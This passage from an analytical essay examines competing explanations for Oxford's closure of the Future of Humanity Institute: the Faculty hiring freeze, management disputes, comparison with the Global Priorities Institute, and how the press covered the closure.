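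In another admission, Sandberg says that as FHI grew, it "somewhat failed" to replace its early informality with something that suited its size. An institute of 40 people needs more structure than a handful of researchers, but FHI held very few planning meetings and gave little weight to hierarchy or process.

These admissions are more credible than the complaints, because Sandberg was commemorating FHI and had no reason to exaggerate its faults. However, he never connects them with the freeze. He describes the freeze in his history of the institute and FHI's neglect of the Faculty separately, in his list of lessons, leaving open whether the neglect led to the freeze.

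Sandberg comes closer to an explanation in his blog post *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, where he says FHI closed because it didn't fit in with the administrative culture around it. He compares Oxford to a coral reef, built up haphazardly from old institutions, with plenty of holes where colourful fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole. It had to risk being eaten or make the hole bigger, which upset the neighbours. He adds that a growing organization has to adapt its outside relationships to its new size.

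The reef comparison explains the timing fairly well. FHI and the Faculty had put up with each other for more than a decade, and the worst trouble came after the institute had reached its full size. This fits a rumour that circulated online after the closure, which attributed the trouble to FHI's attempts to expand through GovAI and the Research Scholars Programme, because the university disliked hiring so many junior people. Someone else who knew of the dispute replied that this was only a small part of the story. But the comparison leaves out that somebody at Oxford decided to impose the hiring freeze.

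### Oxford's account

Oxford gave its first statement to Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers. The university called the closure a "difficult decision", thanked the research team for its contribution to the study of the future, and said researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue to work on the subject.

The university replied to Ough's detailed list of questions with another three sentences. Their wording differs from the statement Oxford had already issued, though Ough describes them as that statement. The university now said it regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It still recognized the institute's contribution but no longer called the decision difficult or thanked the researchers.

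Oxford did not mention the freeze or the Faculty's decision about the contracts in either statement. The closest it came to giving a reason was the word "structures", which suggests a problem with how FHI was organized rather than with what it studied. That may be reading too much into the word, since a press office could use the same sentence for almost any closure.

Oxford's silence means that nobody can check its reasons against documents or its officials' memories. But it doesn't prove that FHI is right. The dispute involved individual employees, one of whom the university had investigated, and employers often refuse to discuss such things in public.

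The only specific reason given is the one Bostrom passed on to Ough, a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Sandberg partly confirms this when he complains of the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring. The two sides seem to agree that the Faculty's office could not cope with FHI, but they disagree about whose fault that was.

FHI could say that it had millions of pounds in unspent grants, enough to pay for another administrator, and that the Faculty had more than three years to find one. The Faculty could reply that a grant for research doesn't necessarily pay for the host's extra office work, and that FHI caused more of that work than it needed to. Neither side has published the figures that would help settle this, such as the size of the Faculty's office or how much FHI's grants contributed to its costs.

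### The dispute among insiders

The claim that FHI caused unnecessary work comes mainly from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked in its administration for four years from 2011. He also became the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a similar institute at Cambridge. After the closure, he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he would expect Bostrom's poor management of the relationship with the Faculty to be the biggest single cause. He also wrote there that "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", in a comment that Ough later quoted.

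As an example, Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that when he arrived, FHI's staff regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh went to see him, and the two began meeting monthly to go through FHI's plans. Nearly everything turned out to be possible, but sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. Its failure to do this had been giving the administrator a lot of extra work. After that, the administrator often worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and one Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

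According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bostrom was stubborn about a huge range of things, from fonts to expensive cups, and FHI treated too many of them as battles to win against the university. This used up FHI's and the Faculty's time, as well as goodwill that FHI needed for more important matters. His advice was to "pick your battles", and he said an institute with strange ideas should be easy to deal with in other ways.

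The story is good evidence that some early conflicts were avoidable, but weaker evidence about the freeze, which began about five years after Ó hÉigeartaigh left. FHI was also much smaller in 2011, and the arrangement depended on one official who was willing to help. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself expected that relations had later become too bad for this approach to work. He was still trying to find solutions with Oxford in 2022, so he had not lost touch entirely.

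Carrick Flynn, who had also managed relations with the Faculty and had read and written the 308 emails, blamed Oxford more. He wrote that FHI died "because Oxford killed it". But he called Ó hÉigeartaigh one of the people who had kept the institute alive, and asked others to take Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously even though he would divide the blame differently, without saying exactly how. He described working between FHI and the Faculty as being caught between a belt grinder and "another bigger belt grinder", which at least implies that both did damage.

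Flynn and Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that FHI's administrators had suffered for their work. Flynn warned against venerating colleagues whose sacrifices had harmed their health, their families and sometimes their careers. Ó hÉigeartaigh said FHI had praised people for working absurdly long hours when it should have fixed what made those hours necessary. The overwork may also have hidden how fragile the institute was, because it let FHI keep going for years without repairing relations with Oxford or leaving it.

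Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and was outside FHI, defended Bostrom. He argued that Bostrom had protected FHI's intellectual independence for longer than anyone else in a similar position had managed. Habryka thought that other institutes, including CSER and another Cambridge centre where Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked, had given in to pressure from their universities and lost their ability to produce important ideas. He granted that Bostrom had probably made many mistakes in dealing with Oxford, but counted FHI's nineteen years as a success.

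Ó hÉigeartaigh rejected this view of the Cambridge centres. He also said Habryka was mixing up intellectual integrity, compliance with the host's procedures, and maintaining relationships with its staff. On that view, FHI could have filled in the forms without changing its research. This seems right for most of the examples given, such as risk assessments for trips, which don't affect the traveller's views on AI. The argument is less convincing for appointments, because the Faculty's procedures did influence whom FHI could hire, and so what it could study.

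Habryka partly changed his position after private conversations with other people from FHI. He wrote that he now had more sympathy for the view that people were rewriting history to make the university a "boogeyman", and that a lack of "empathy and practicality" towards Oxford had hurt both sides. He still disagreed with Ó hÉigeartaigh about which institutes had done good work.

Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, criticized the management and the research. She told Ough that a good part of FHI's work was low-quality and perhaps harmful. FHI's researchers tended to treat AI, pandemics and other dangers as separate risks, while Cremer thinks they should have studied the institutions and incentives that raise the overall level of risk. Intensive farming, for example, makes new animal diseases more likely, and better protective equipment doesn't change that. According to Ough, FHI usually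 answered that such work is valid but unlikely to produce quick results, especially at a small institute.

Cremer called Bostrom's leadership autocratic and said he had overridden the signs that something was wrong at FHI, as a brain can override the body's signals of stress. She said one might want his stubbornness in a philosopher, but not in the head of an institute in a "deeply political" setting. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who admired much more of FHI's work than she did, said the same stubbornness had helped produce both FHI's independence and its trouble with the Faculty, and he wished Bostrom had applied it more selectively.

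This criticism predates the closure. The researcher who joined in October 2021 and posts online as jtm wrote in early 2023 that they had left partly because of a lack of management, support and strategy. Cotton-Barratt had made related complaints in his 2021 resignation letter. Such different critics are unlikely to have invented the same weakness, but none of them can say how much it mattered to the officials who imposed the freeze.

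### Another institute in the same Faculty

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which kept hiring when FHI could not, is the best available comparison. According to jtm, it shared FHI's offices in Trajan House and some of its funders. Another commenter suggested that GPI could hire because an outside charity, the Forethought Foundation, helped it bypass the Faculty. The former researcher replied that, as far as they knew, most or all of GPI's staff were university employees. In November 2024, Ough noted that GPI had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy.

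GPI's record makes it less likely that hostility to effective altruism explains the freeze. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that Oxford had a "weird beef" with the movement, which had to come from a personal grudge. But GPI employed William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and worked on similar questions about the long-term future. If the Faculty had wanted effective altruists out, it would have had little reason to let GPI keep recruiting them. Another former member of FHI wondered whether academics elsewhere had resented its fame. This is possible, but nobody has given an example.

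But the comparison doesn't show that FHI's management was to blame. Ough calls GPI "less zany" than FHI and "more academically legible", meaning that other academics could more easily understand and judge its work. That alone would have made its appointments easier for a philosophy department to assess, whoever was in charge. The difference also fits Bowerman's explanation that FHI and the Faculty valued different kinds of work. FHI could probably have learned from how GPI dealt with the Faculty, but it could not have copied GPI completely without becoming a different institute.

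Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced the Human-Centered AI Lab, also in the Faculty of Philosophy, and promised "a vibrant community for big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes Oxford designed the lab to replace FHI, with entirely new staff and more deference to classical philosophy.

He gives no evidence for this beyond the timing and the description, and plans for the lab may have had nothing to do with FHI. The announcement is slightly at odds with the explanation that Oxford lacked the capacity to manage FHI, since a new lab also needs appointments and accounts. But a new lab is much less work to manage than an institute with a backlog of grants and a long quarrel with the university. The announcement is better evidence that the Faculty did not object to big questions about AI as such.

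### The press

News outlets mostly relied on FHI's account of its troubles with the Faculty, but differed in what they put first. 404 Media, a technology news site, introduced FHI as a research group concerned with the existential risks of AI, then quoted the closing statement's passage about the freeze, clearly attributing it to FHI.

The Oxford Times began with Elon Musk, who had once given the institute money. It wrote that the Faculty had shut FHI down, although Oxford said in its statement that the decision was the university's. It then quoted FHI on the "headwinds" and Sandberg on the "suffocation". The Guardian also led with Musk. Its headline, as Ough quotes it, was "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher", and he says the newspaper then retold the scandals of effective altruism. Ough plainly disliked the article, so his summary may not be entirely fair.

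Musk's name made FHI recognizable but gave a misleading idea of who funded it. He made a single donation. In 2015, FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from a programme of AI safety grants that Musk had largely funded. Open Philanthropy later promised the institute about £15 million.

Cherwell put "eugenics on steroids" in its headline and opened with FHI's part in developing effective altruism and longtermism, which it called controversial. It then reported Bostrom's and Sandberg's complaints about bureaucracy. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity*, a commentary from a US group critical of human genetic engineering, went further and called FHI's ideas "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies".

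Neither Oxford nor FHI has given Bostrom's email as the reason for the closure, though readers could easily get that impression from articles that open with it. Journalists had good reason to mention the email, because it was the most public event of FHI's last years and the university had suspended him over it.

The Decoder, a technology news site, covered more of the final report than its complaints. It reported the block on hiring and fundraising as Sandberg's claim, and followed it with a section headed "Existential risk: university politics". In the Nature news story *Future of Humanity Institute shuts*, Adam (2024) asked what would come next for research on the deep future. Daily Nous obtained a short statement from Oxford, which was new evidence.

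Ough did by far the most new reporting. He interviewed Bostrom and many former staff, and read Cotton-Barratt's letter. Almost everything the public knows about the negotiated thaws in the freeze, the appeal to the vice-chancellor and the plans to save FHI comes from him.

Ough's view of the dispute shifted slightly between the article and the book. In the article, he writes that the university saw FHI as more of a "bureaucratic sinner" than a victim, although Oxford had not told him this. In the book, he says in his own voice that FHI may have been a victim but was also a sinner. He also drops the word "every" from his statement that former staff believed the Faculty's measures were meant to throttle their work, and he adds Cremer's criticism.

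Ough is partial to FHI. He first visited as a young reporter, describes his younger self as "breathless", and still admires much of what the institute did. Bostrom has put the book chapter on his own website, which suggests that he finds it acceptable despite its criticism of his management. Nobody who worked in the Faculty's office appears in either the article or the book, which is a bigger limitation than Ough's partiality.
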